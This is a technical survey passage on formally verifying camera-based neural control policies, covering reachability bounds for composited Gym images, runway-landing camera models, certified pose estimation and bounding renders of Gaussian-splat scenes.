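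Converting a range of states into a range of parameters already introduces some over-approximation. Suppose the first arm is 40 pixels long and θ₁ lies between 45° and 50°. The horizontal offset of its end runs from 25.7 to 28.3 pixels and the vertical offset from 28.3 to 30.6. The algorithm bounds each parameter separately, so it also allows the largest horizontal offset together with the largest vertical one. That point is 41.7 pixels from the pivot, which a 40-pixel arm cannot reach. The parameter range therefore includes pictures in which the second arm is detached from the first. The result is still sound, but the verifier also has to bound the policy's response to these impossible pictures.

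### Putting the picture back together

To recombine the entities, Estornell and colleagues use alpha compositing, the usual way for graphics programs to lay partly transparent pictures over one another. With n entities, the value of a pixel is

o(x) = Y₀ · ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Yᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here Yᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and mask values at that pixel after entity i has moved, and Y₀ is the background colour. The factor 1 − αᵢ is the share of the pixel that entity i leaves uncovered. The background colour is multiplied by this factor for every entity, so it shows only where nothing covers it. Entities are numbered from back to front, and each contributes its colour times its mask value, reduced by the share that the entities in front of it cover.

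In Acrobot, for example, the first arm (brightness 0.2) might cover a pixel completely while the second arm (brightness 0.6) covers half of it, against a white background of brightness 1. The background contributes nothing because 1 − α₁ = 0. The first arm contributes 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the pixel's value is 0.4.

Each mask value occurs more than once in this equation, because an entity both adds its own colour and hides what lies behind it. This makes the equation easy to bound badly. Suppose a single entity of colour 1 lies over a background of 0.5, and its mask value α is between 0.2 and 0.6. The pixel's value is

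0.5 · (1 − α) + 1 · α = 0.5 + 0.5α

so it lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If a verifier bounds the two terms on the left separately, the background term lies in [0.2, 0.4] and the entity term in [0.2, 0.6]. Their sum lies in [0.4, 1.0], which is three times as wide as the true range. To reach 0.4, the entity would have to hide 60% of the background while adding only 20% of its own colour.

CROWN avoids this error when the colours are constants. It computes the exact range because it adds the coefficients of α, here −0.5 and 1, before substituting any limits on α.

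The problem returns when two uncertain quantities are multiplied, as 1 − α₁ and 1 − α₂ are at a pixel near the edges of both arms. Their product is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between two planes. A standard way to do this is the McCormick relaxation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses it for a product in its own image model. For factors a and b between 0 and 1, the plane a + b − 1 lies below the product and the plane a lies above it. When both factors are 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the planes give bounds of 0 and 0.5.

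The gap shrinks quickly as the ranges narrow. If each factor has a range of width 0.4, the planes differ from the product by only 0.04 at the midpoint. Many pixels add no error because they stay well inside or well outside an arm over the whole parameter range, so their mask values are constant and the product is linear. Estornell and colleagues plotted the image bounds before and after blending and saw no significant loosening, but they compared them only visually, at chosen parameter values.

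*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) combines shapes more simply, without the repeated masks. It adds the images of several polygons and caps the sum at 1, with each polygon occurring only once. But a capped sum works only if all the polygons have the same brightness, so it cannot represent a dark arm passing in front of a light one.

### From one set of states to the next

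The algorithm computes each time step in five stages:

1. It converts the range of states into a range for each transformation parameter.
2. For each entity, DeepG fits a lower and an upper line to the colour and the mask value of every pixel, as functions of that entity's parameters.
3. CROWN passes these lines through the compositing equation, adding one entity at a time, to get a lower and an upper line for every pixel of the finished image.
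4. CROWN passes the image bounds through the policy, which gives bounds on the action.
5. CROWN passes the range of states and the action bounds through the dynamics, which gives a box containing every possible next state.

The box then becomes the range of states for the next time step.

Stages 3 and 4 require a change to CROWN. The standard version starts from inputs with constant limits, which would discard each pixel's dependence on the angle, so Estornell and colleagues wrote a version that can start from lines instead. Working backwards from the action u, it first finds a bound in terms of the pixel values y₁, y₂ and so on:

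u ≥ c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + d

The method replaces each pixel that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each pixel that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a linear function of a few angles and offsets, and the minimum of this function over the ranges of those angles and offsets is a lower limit on the action. The same substitution was used to certify the sliding white bar.

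Stage 5 needs a formula for the dynamics. For a version of CartPole in which the pole starts out hanging down, *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) gives the cart's acceleration as

v̇ = (F + m_p l ω² sin ϑ − m_p l ω̇ cos ϑ) / (m_c + m_p)

F is the force on the cart, ϑ the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity and ω̇ its angular acceleration. The cart's mass m_c is 1.0 kg, the pole's mass m_p is 0.1 kg, and half the pole's length, l, is 0.5 m. If the pole is upright and still, each newton of force changes the cart's speed by about 0.02 m/s over one time step of 0.02 s.

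If the verifier can only show that the force is between 4 and 6 N, the cart's next speed is uncertain by about 0.04 m/s. Gym computes the next position from the old speed, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the cart's position, or the image, until one step later.

In Gym's standard CartPole, the policy can only push the cart left or right with a force of 10 N. If a verifier cannot rule out either action, its box has to include the results of both, and the resulting cart velocities differ by about 0.4 m/s.

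### The reachable sets

Each policy in the experiments is a fully connected network with six layers. Estornell and colleagues trained policies for colour images of 25 × 25, 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 pixels. They simulated the system from sampled starting states and plotted the resulting states inside the boxes.

At 100 × 100 pixels, they report useful reachable sets for several steps ahead on all three tasks. They set no threshold for "useful", so this judgement is based on the plots. They also report that for CartPole and Acrobot, no earlier method could produce an outer approximation under geometric transformations for even a single step. They presumably omit Pendulum from that claim because it has only one moving part, so rotating the whole image is enough.

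The boxes grew most in Acrobot, particularly for the angle of the second arm. In CartPole, the boxes for successive steps overlapped heavily, because the policy keeps the pole up with small movements in alternating directions, which keep the state within a small range.

Estornell and colleagues compute the boxes but report no safety check on them. For CartPole, a safety certificate would also require checking that the pole stays within, say, 12° of upright in every box. The results show how tightly the method can follow the system, but not what share of starting states it can prove safe.

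Slackness measures how tightly the box fits. It is the distance between each side of the box and the nearest sampled state, summed over all state variables. If a box for one angle runs from 40° to 50° and the samples lie between 42° and 47°, the upper slackness is 3° and the lower slackness is 2°. The samples approximate the true reachable set and may miss its most extreme states, in which case slackness overstates how loose the box is. The sum also mixes angles with speeds, so slackness values for CartPole and Acrobot are not comparable.

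Slackness grew with the number of steps in every setting. Estornell and colleagues attribute this to the natural growth of uncertainty over time, but that can explain only part of it. Slackness measures the distance between the samples and the box, and the samples spread out when the real set of states does. Some of the increase may come from a fixed number of samples covering a larger set less densely. The rest is approximation error that builds up from step to step.

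### Why the boxes grow

A pendulum making small swings shows how boxes can grow even when the real set of states does not. Without friction, the pendulum's state moves in a circle around the origin at constant speed on a plot of angle against angular velocity, in suitable units. A square of starting states rotates around the origin in the same way and keeps its size.

Suppose one time step is an eighth of a full swing. After one step, the square has turned by 45°, and the smallest box with horizontal and vertical sides that contains it is √2 times as wide as the original square. In the next step, the verifier turns this box by 45°, including the corners that contain no real states, and draws another box around the result. After eight steps, the real states are back where they started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network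 Feedback Loops* (2023) calls this compounding error the wrapping effect.

Treating the state and the action as independent causes a similar loss. Take a system with one state variable x, in which the next state is x + u and the policy chooses u = −x/2. The policy halves x at every step, so a starting range of [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. If the verifier records only that x is in [−1, 1] and u is in [−0.5, 0.5], it computes the next state's range as [−1.5, 1.5]. Bounding the action with linear functions of the state prevents this within a single step. But at the end of the step, the verifier still keeps only a separate range for each state variable, which discards any relationship between them, such as the fact that a pole leaning further right is also falling faster.

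When a policy acts on images, the boxes also grow for another reason. A wider box contains a wider range of angles, so more pixels change and straight lines fit the curves of their values less closely. This loosens the bounds on the action, which makes the next box wider still.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) later verified policies for CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar (another Gym task) and a simulated braking car, and found that the vision part caused most of the remaining over-approximation. This suggests that the image stage matters a great deal. However, the paper used a learned network in place of the camera, so the vision part's share could differ for composited images.

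The obvious remedy is to compute the set several steps ahead in one calculation instead of drawing a box at every step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), an earlier paper by Everett and colleagues, identified the accumulation of error as an open problem and suggested this remedy. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes how the verifier can join several copies of the system end to end and bound the whole chain. For the pendulum, eight turns of 45° then combine into one full turn, and the final box is exact.

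The same idea works for backward reachability, which starts from the forbidden states and finds the states that can lead to them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) explains that drawing a box at every step compounds the error there too, whereas calculating over the whole chain requires a box only at the step of interest.

For image-based policies, such a chain is very large. Ten steps with 100 × 100 colour images involve 300,000 pixel values and ten copies of the policy. Akinwande and colleagues use this kind of analysis on image-based systems, but only for the sets of starting states that methods needing less computation leave undecided. Estornell and colleagues repeat the one-step calculation instead, though they expect that this analysis or splitting the initial set would give tighter bounds.

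DeepG needs a range of angles before it can fit any lines, so in a combined calculation the verifier would still have to compute a box at each step to supply that range. But it could use the box only for fitting the lines and express the final bounds in terms of the starting state.

### Image size and run time

Estornell and colleagues found that the boxes were looser at higher image resolutions. The effect was strongest in Acrobot, where slackness rose much faster for the policy that used 100 × 100 images than for those that used smaller ones. The researchers offer two possible explanations, but their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

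Larger images are harder to bound. If an arm is 10 pixels long in a 25 × 25 image, a 5° rotation moves its tip by 0.9 pixels. In a 100 × 100 image, the same arm is 40 pixels long and its tip moves by 3.5 pixels. A pixel near the tip may then change from background to arm and back within the 5°, and a pair of straight lines cannot closely bound its value over that range. The first layer of the policy also adds up 30,000 pixel values instead of 1,875, and each has its own slack in its bounds.

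The other explanation is that the policies behave differently. A fully connected network accepts only one image size, so each resolution needs its own policy. PPO may have learned a policy that swings the arms more erratically at 100 × 100. Small differences between starting states would then grow over time, making the policy harder for any verifier to certify.

To tell the two apart, one could add a layer in front of the 25 × 25 policy that averages a 100 × 100 image down to 25 × 25. The policy's behaviour would hardly change, so any extra looseness would come from the larger image. Training several policies at each resolution would also show how much looseness varies between policies with the same image size.

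The table gives the time, in seconds, to bound the observation at one time step on a machine with an Intel i9 processor and an Nvidia 4090 graphics card.

| Image size in pixels | CartPole | Pendulum | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 4.83 | 0.36 | 4.92 |
| 50 × 50 | 5.96 | 1.13 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 17.28 | 4.32 | 26.20 |

Going from 50 × 50 to 100 × 100 quadruples the number of pixels and multiplies the time by 2.9 to 4.3. At these sizes, the time is therefore roughly proportional to the number of pixels.

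These times cover only stages 1 to 3, which end with bounds on the finished image. Computing a reachable set takes longer because it also involves the policy and the dynamics, and the computation must be repeated at every step. For ten steps of Acrobot at 100 × 100 pixels, the image bounds alone would take more than four minutes. Later steps would probably take longer than early ones, because DeepG's search for the worst violation slows down as the range of angles widens. A standard CartPole episode lasts up to 500 steps, so at 17.28 seconds per step, the image bounds for one starting box would take up to 2.4 hours. The boxes would probably become too wide to use long before the end of the episode.

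Super-DeepG might shorten this considerably, but at 250 grid cells per parameter, the three parameters of Acrobot's second arm would require about 15.6 million cells for every pixel. Writing the arm's position in terms of θ₁ and θ₂ would reduce this to 62,500. It would also exclude images in which the second arm is detached from the first.

### What the method takes for granted

The certificate depends on the formula for the dynamics, which is exact in Gym because the simulator uses the same formula. A real cart, however, has friction and a motor that responds with a delay. Akinwande and colleagues allow for such errors by adding a bounded disturbance to the equations of motion. The same addition should work here, although it would make every box wider.

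Verification also needs access to the state. The policy receives images, but the certificate covers a set of states. It might guarantee, for instance, that the system stays within certain limits if the arm starts between 40° and 45°. Anyone relying on it has to know that the arm is in that range. A simulator provides the angle at any time, but a robot whose only sensor is a camera would have to estimate it from the image, and if the estimate is wrong, the arm could be outside the certified range. Estornell and colleagues say that their method suits training in simulation and that use on real systems would require further guarantees.

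Even in simulation, the composited image may differ slightly from the simulator's along the edges of an arm. Gym draws the arm by filling in a polygon at the current angle, whereas the compositing equation rotates a stored picture of the arm and interpolates between its pixels. A certificate for the composited image is strictly valid only if the policy receives that image or the verifier adds a margin for the difference.

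Estornell and colleagues list camera movement among the changes that geometric transformations can describe, but their experiments don't include it. For a camera that has rolled on its mount, the verifier could rotate every layer, including the background, by one extra angle, treated as an additional state variable that never changes. However, the box at each step would allow the full range of camera angles, regardless of the angle at the previous step. The certificate would then also cover a camera that jumps to a new angle at every step, so it would be harder to obtain than necessary.

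The method's most limiting assumption is that the scene separates into flat layers. Each object must keep the same appearance and the same place in the front-to-back order as it moves. The three Gym tasks meet these conditions because their images consist of flat shapes. A real robot arm that turns towards the camera reveals new surfaces, casts a moving shadow, and may pass behind an object it was just in front of. Rotating and shifting a cut-out picture of the arm reproduces none of these effects. Even a flat marking on the ground changes shape when a camera approaches it at an angle, because its near edge grows faster in the image than its far edge.

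## Landing an aircraft from images of a runway

Estornell and colleagues rotate and shift flat layers, which cannot reproduce how a runway changes shape in the image as an aircraft descends towards it. If the camera only rolls about its line of sight, the image rotates, apart from new scenery at the edges. But when the camera moves forward, each point in the image shifts by an amount that depends on its distance from the camera, which a flat image does not record. A verifier therefore needs a model of where things are in the scene.

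### Projecting a runway corner

The standard model is the pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point. If something lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, it appears at

u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z

Here u and v are the distances in pixels to the right of and below the image's centre, and f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera has pitched or turned, the program first converts X, Y and Z to the camera's axes.

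In this example, the runway is 40 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the aircraft is above the extended centreline with a level camera whose focal length is 250 pixels. When the aircraft is 1,000 m before the runway and 100 m up, the near right corner is 20 m to the right, 100 m below and 1,000 m ahead. It appears 250 × 20 / 1,000 = 5 pixels right of the image centre and 25 pixels below it. The table adds a second aircraft position and the far right corner.

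| Corner | From 1,000 m away, 100 m up | From 500 m away, 60 m up |
|---|---|---|
| Near right | 5 right, 25 down | 10 right, 30 down |
| Far right | 1.25 right, 6.25 down | 1.43 right, 4.29 down |

Between the two positions, the near corner moves down the image and the far corner moves up. The near end of the runway is four times as wide as the far end in the first image and seven times as wide in the second. Rotations, shifts and changes of scale preserve the ratio between any two lengths in an image, so no combination of them can turn the first image into the second.

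The division by Z also makes it easy to compute bounds on the projection that are too loose. If the aircraft flies straight from the first position to the second, the near corner stays between 25 and 30 pixels below the centre. A verifier that bounds height and distance separately must also allow for a height of 60 m at a distance of 1,000 m and a height of 100 m at a distance of 500 m, which widens the range to between 15 and 50 pixels.

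### The camera as a neural network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, represent the camera as a neural network whose weights they calculate by hand from the camera's fixed properties, such as its number of pixels. They attach this network to the front of the controller, much as Mohapatra and colleagues attached rotation to a classifier. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input and returns a control action, so an ordinary network verifier can analyze it. Other researchers had used learned image generators in place of the camera, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that these generators had been compared with the real camera only on samples.

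Santa Cruz and Shoukry's scene consists of the two long edges of the runway. A pixel is 1 if one of these lines passes through it and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise-linear functions, but projecting the lines onto the image involves division. They therefore describe the aircraft's state by the image coordinates of the ends of a runway line, (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂). The division takes place in the conversion to these coordinates, outside the network.

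The network then has to find out which pixels the line crosses. Let A and B be two neighbouring corners of a pixel. The runway line crosses the side AB if two conditions hold:

- the ends of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B
- A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway line

The sign of a simple expression shows which side of a line a point is on. A and B are fixed numbers, so the expressions for the first condition are linear in the coordinates. Those for the second also contain the product term u₁v₂ − v₁u₂, which the network receives as a fifth input. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, so the network compares signs by computing these absolute values, each from two ReLUs. Checking all four sides takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 × 16 image.

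### From single regions to a flight path

The closed-loop proof has four stages:

1. It divides the space of picture coordinates into small cubes.
2. For each cube, it computes the controller's action at the centre and the state that follows. It then draws an arrow to every cube the aircraft could reach. This allows for starting elsewhere in the cube and for an action that differs from the central one by up to a limit μ.
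3. A model checker, a program that searches such graphs exhaustively, tests whether any path violates the safety property. Santa Cruz and Shoukry raise μ for as long as the property still holds.
4. A network verifier checks in each cube that the combined network's action never differs from the central action by more than the largest μ found.

Stage 4 consists of one-step certificates, and the graph joins them into a closed-loop certificate. The method is sound, and choosing μ first removes the need to compute how much the action actually varies within a cube, which existing tools bound only very loosely.

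Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested it on a controller with two layers of 128 neurons, trained by imitation learning on recorded landings, not by reinforcement learning. The simulated aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s and always points along the runway, and the controller sets only how fast its pitch changes. The images are 16 × 16 pixels, and the coordinate space has 4,096 cubes.

The largest acceptable μ was 1.1 radians per second. Building and searching the graph took 2,000 seconds for the smallest μ tested and 7,000 for the largest. The network verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days on one machine. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, and they give verification times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500.

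The safety property rules out only one unsafe condition, in which the aircraft is 800 m away and 200 m up with a pitch of 1 radian, or 57°. The graph search covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, during which the aircraft flies 50 m. A μ of 1.1 radians per second lets the pitch rate vary by 63° per second within a single cube, so the controller could pass without being precise. The framework can express the requirement that the aircraft eventually touches down with level pitch, but the experiment did not test it.

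Larger images are the main obstacle. At 640 × 480 pixels, the camera network would need about 21 million ReLUs for each runway line. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the number of pixels and the lack of noise in their camera model as limitations of the method.

### Bounding the aircraft's pose first

Another approach splits the policy into an estimator, which computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from the image, and a controller, which computes an action from that pose. One proof bounds the estimator's error. The closed-loop proof then doesn't need to model pixels, because it only has to show that the controller is safe for every sequence of errors within that bound.

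This works only for a policy built in these two parts, since a network that maps pixels directly to actions produces no pose estimate to bound. The split also loses information about how errors in successive images are related. An estimator that places the aircraft 1 m too far right in one image will probably do so in the next, but the second proof has to cover errors that can change to their worst value at every moment.

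In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) used their camera model for the first of these proofs. For each small region of aircraft states, they computed which pixels the runway could occupy. Given a real image, the method keeps only those pixels and checks whether they show the geometry of a runway seen from that region. A match bounds the aircraft's state. If a separate neural estimator gives a state outside the bound, the method uses the centre of the region instead.

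The images came from an event camera, a sensor that reacts to changes in brightness and so picks out edges. They showed a 30 cm model runway at 640 × 480 pixels. Preparing the filters took about 20 minutes per region, or nine hours for all 27. The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that clutter doesn't touch the pixels next to the real runway. An airport with two parallel runways could break the first assumption.

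*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) extends the idea to all six numbers of a pose, three for position and three for orientation, and needs no trained network. The target is a list of flat polygons with known corners, such as the digits painted on a runway. Before the flight, the method divides the range of poses into boxes and computes, for each box, every pixel the target could light up. It also bounds each corner's position in the picture by a linear function of the pose plus an error term, so that it can later infer the pose from the picture.

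For each image, the method first discards every box that is inconsistent with the lit pixels, then uses the corners to narrow the remaining boxes. In the descent above, the near corner lies 20 + 5,000/Z pixels below the centre. If it appears between 26.5 and 27.5 pixels down, the aircraft must be between 667 and 769 m away, compared with the original range of 500 to 1,000 m. Each corner adds such a constraint, and the true pose must satisfy all of them.

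Ladner and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated views of each of three runway markings, at 200 × 200 pixels. The true pose was inside the certified set every time. Each volume in the table is an average, given as a share of the full range of poses.

| Marking | Preparation | Time per image | Volume of certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 30 | 1.86 hours | 2.81 s | 0.16% |
| The letter R | 0.53 hours | 2.10 s | 0.30% |
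| Stripes | 0.17 hours | 2.10 s | 0.64% |

These volumes make the estimates look more precise than they are, because a pose has six dimensions. If a set shrinks equally in all six, a volume of 0.16% still leaves 34% of the range in each. The actual sets are not evenly shaped, and they are tighter close to the runway. The computation is also slow. An aircraft flying at 25 m/s covers 70 m in 2.8 seconds, so the certified set describes where it was, and a controller would have to extend the set to account for that movement. The code runs in MATLAB on a laptop processor, and Ladner and colleagues expect large speedups from a faster language and a GPU.

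Ladner and colleagues also used 138 real event-camera images of the warning sign for slow-moving vehicles. The certified set contained the measured pose for every image. Its average volume was 5.54% on raw images and 1.17% after simple noise removal. The proof allows up to 3,072 wrong pixels, or 1% of the image, a limit they determined from experiment. It also assumes that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges. In flight, nobody can check either condition directly, because the noise-free image is unknown.

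### Verifying a controller that receives a wrong pose

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, address the second proof. They assume that the controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, where e can be any error within fixed limits. Their method works backwards from failure. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, such as the edge of the runway, with negative values for states that have already failed. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that the worst sequence of errors can force between time t and the end of the test. In small time steps Δt, a computer can calculate it as

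V(x, t) = min over e of min( l(x), V(x + Δt · f(x, π(x + e)), t + Δt) )

Here f is the rate at which the state changes. At the final time, V equals l, and the calculation works backward in time from there over a grid of states. The aircraft is safe if it starts in any state where V is positive. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous version of this rule, a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

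The error limit can determine whether an aircraft stays on the runway. Suppose the aircraft is p metres to the right of the centreline, the runway ends 10 m to either side, and the controller produces a sideways speed of −0.5(p + e), where e is the error in the aircraft's apparent position. The worst error makes the aircraft appear too far left, so it steers right. With errors of up to 8 m, an aircraft that starts on the centreline drifts towards 8 m but never reaches the edge. With errors of up to 12 m, it can leave the runway after 3.6 seconds, which a 4-second test would detect but a 3-second test would miss.

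Lin and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from wing camera images, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a turning rate. The system does not use reinforcement learning. The state has three variables, and computing V for a 20-second run took at most two seconds on a graphics card.

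The error limits came from simulated runway images set aside for testing. Lin and colleagues widened the limits to cover more of the observed errors, and the aircraft's starting state remained safe up to 99.68% coverage. At 99.7%, the original controller failed, but the method found other settings for the formula that were still safe.

The proof therefore depends on the errors in flight staying within limits measured on test images. Those limits contained 99.68% of the test errors. A 20-second run at ten images per second uses 200 images, so if errors were independent and as common as in the test set, there would be a 47% chance of at least one falling outside the limits, although one bad estimate would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had avoided error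 limits by running a taxiing controller on simulated images, but they were looking for failures and did not try to prove that there were none.

Lin and colleagues use a successor of CROWN to bound the actions a neural controller could take under any allowed error. They tested this on a simulated rover whose controller imitates a conventional planner. They also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verifier that propagates sets of states. NNV's estimate of the unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. NNV drew a new box at every step, which led to the wrapping effect, while their method avoids this by using a fixed grid. But the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. The solver is also only accurate to the spacing of the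 grid, and the paper gives no bound on that numerical error.

Nobody has yet joined the two proofs in these papers. Ladner and colleagues do not verify a controller, and Lin and colleagues measure their error limits on samples instead of proving them. Joining the proofs would require a limit on the size of the certified pose set that holds for every pose along the route, and the sets found so far may be too large for a controller to tolerate.

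### Is a runway too easy?

The main objection to this work is that a runway is an unusually simple visual target. Its shape is known in advance, and it has few markings.

In both camera models, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines or polygons, but the extra detail helps to determine the pose. In the table above, the number 30 took eleven times as long to prepare as the stripes, but its certified set was a quarter of the size. A target that is too plain can look the same from different places. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, which certifies a trained pose estimator for flat targets, has to exclude orientations from which two distant poses produce the same image.

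The need for a known shape is a more serious restriction. International standards fix the shape of runway markings and road signs, and a factory can put a printed marker wherever a robot needs one. But a robot that picks up unfamiliar objects has no list of polygons describing them. Even on a runway, the certificate covers an image of only black and white shapes, while a policy trained on colour images may react to anything in view.

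Modeling lighting would require each pixel to hold a brightness instead of a 0 or 1. The contrast and brightness parameters that DeepG handles can represent a uniformly darker picture, but not a shadow across half the runway or glare from wet asphalt, which depend on the sun's position and the runway surface. At night, lamps are visible instead of paint, so the verifier needs a different model. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) treats a morning setting at an airport as one aspect of the scene, and a certificate for that scene would not cover the evening.

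Occlusion can make the pose method exclude the true pose. If a vehicle hides part of the number 30, the remaining lit pixels still fit the correct box of poses. But the next step looks for every corner among the lit pixels, so it may match a hidden corner to the wrong pixel. To stay sound, the method would have to allow for any corner being missing, which would enlarge the certified set.

A short list of shapes can't describe a textured scene, because every patch of asphalt or grass has its own brightness. *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) handles ordinary photographs by using a trained network to find an object's key points and conformal calibration to bound their locations. The resulting set of poses contains the true pose with a stated probability.

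A deterministic bound may still be possible for flat ground. A fixed formula relates two pinhole views of a plane, giving each source coordinate as a ratio of two linear functions of the pixel's position. DeepG could use this formula in place of a rotation, though the division would make the curves harder to bound. Trees and buildings stand above the plane and hide different parts of the ground as the aircraft moves, so bounding their pixels requires a three-dimensional model of the whole scene.

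## Camera motion through a reconstructed three-dimensional scene

A designer can build a three-dimensional model of a scene out of triangles, or the model can be reconstructed from photographs of a real place, for which Gaussian splatting is a popular method. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced AbstractSplat, the first method that bounds every pixel in images rendered from a Gaussian-splat scene over a continuous range of camera positions and orientations. The bounds can therefore cover a camera that has slipped on its mount, including the resulting changes in perspective.

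### A scene made of blobs

A splat scene is a list of semi-transparent blobs, often hundreds of thousands of them. Each blob is a three-dimensional Gaussian, densest at its centre and fading smoothly in every direction. It has a centre, an opacity between 0 and 1, a colour, and a covariance matrix that sets its size, shape and orientation.

A program builds the scene from photographs taken at known camera poses. It renders the blobs from the same poses, measures how much the rendered images differ from the photographs, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. As *PG-3DGS* (2026) explains, every rendering step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each parameter affects each pixel. *GaussFly* (2026) uses such scenes to train camera-based policies by reinforcement learning.

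The renderer finds the colour of the pixel at position u in four steps:

1. It converts each blob's centre and covariance matrix to the camera's axes.
2. It projects each blob onto the image, where the blob becomes a flat Gaussian with centre m and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix S. The exact projection has no simple form, so the renderer uses a linear approximation around the blob's centre. It also records the blob's depth d.
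3. It computes each blob's effective opacity at the pixel, a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − m)), where o is the blob's own opacity.
4. It sorts the blobs by depth and blends their colours, so that each blob partly hides those behind it.

AbstractSplat follows the same steps for a whole set of camera poses and encloses the result of each step between two linear functions of the pose. CROWN can handle the first two steps because they consist of additions and multiplications. Li and colleagues multiply the formulas through by the depth, which removes the division that loosened the runway bounds. CROWN can also handle the exponential in step 3, which curves upwards and so lies above any tangent and below the straight line joining its end points. The matrix inverse S⁻¹ and the sorting need special treatment.

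### Inverting an uncertain matrix

The formula for the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix divides by the determinant. If S has rows (p, q) and (q, r), the determinant is pr − q². For a long, thin blob, the determinant is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so slight uncertainty in the entries has a large effect on the inverse.

Li and colleagues give an example in which p lies between 0.3158 and 0.3196, q between 0.3203 and 0.3226, and r between 0.3500 and 0.3508. No entry varies by much more than 1%, but the determinant can range from 0.0065 to 0.0095. Their bounds on the first entry of the inverse are 37.9 and 51.9.

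AbstractSplat avoids dividing by the uncertain determinant by using a Taylor series. For a single number x near 1, the series is

1/x = 1 − (x − 1) + (x − 1)² − …

It contains only additions and multiplications. If x lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the series stops after the squared term, the error is at most 0.2³ / (1 − 0.2) = 0.01. For a matrix, AbstractSplat picks a reference matrix S₀ in the middle of the range and inverts it exactly. With E = −(S − S₀)S₀⁻¹, the approximation is

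S⁻¹ ≈ S₀⁻¹ (I + E + E² + … + Eᵏ)

and the error is at most ‖S₀⁻¹‖ · ‖E‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖E‖). Here I is the identity matrix and ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of E. AbstractSplat subtracts this error from the approximation for the lower bound and adds it for the upper bound. The error formula is valid only if ‖E‖ is below 1, so the program splits the input range until that holds. By default, k is 8.

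In a test on a matrix whose entries varied by up to 0.4, the textbook formula gave bounds with a total width of 1.22. The series reduced this to 0.70, close to the 0.66 that sampling found.

The series helps little with very thin blobs, because their inverses vary a lot. Li and colleagues therefore retrained one scene with a penalty on long, thin blobs, and the pixel bounds became visibly tighter. Different sets of blobs can represent the same place, and some sets are much easier to verify than others.

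### Which blob is in front

Suppose two white blobs overlap at a pixel against a black background. Blob A has an effective opacity of 0.8, and blob B, which is always 1 m further away, has an effective opacity of 0.5. Blob A contributes 0.8 and lets through 20% of the light from B, so the pixel's value is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If the camera can now move forwards or backwards, so that A is between 4 and 6 m away and B is between 5 and 7 m away, the ranges overlap. A verifier that records only these ranges cannot determine which blob is in front, so it must allow either opacity in either place in the sorted list. The smallest value it allows is 0.5 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.6. The largest is 0.8 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white and could occur only if blob A were both in front of B and behind it.

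The bounds on a pixel are looser when the blobs that might cover it differ in colour. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, the upper limits on all three colour channels are high, so the pixel's upper bound is close to white.

AbstractSplat replaces the sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs. Let Ind(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The pixel's colour is

Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · ∏ⱼ (1 − aⱼ · Ind(dᵢ − dⱼ))

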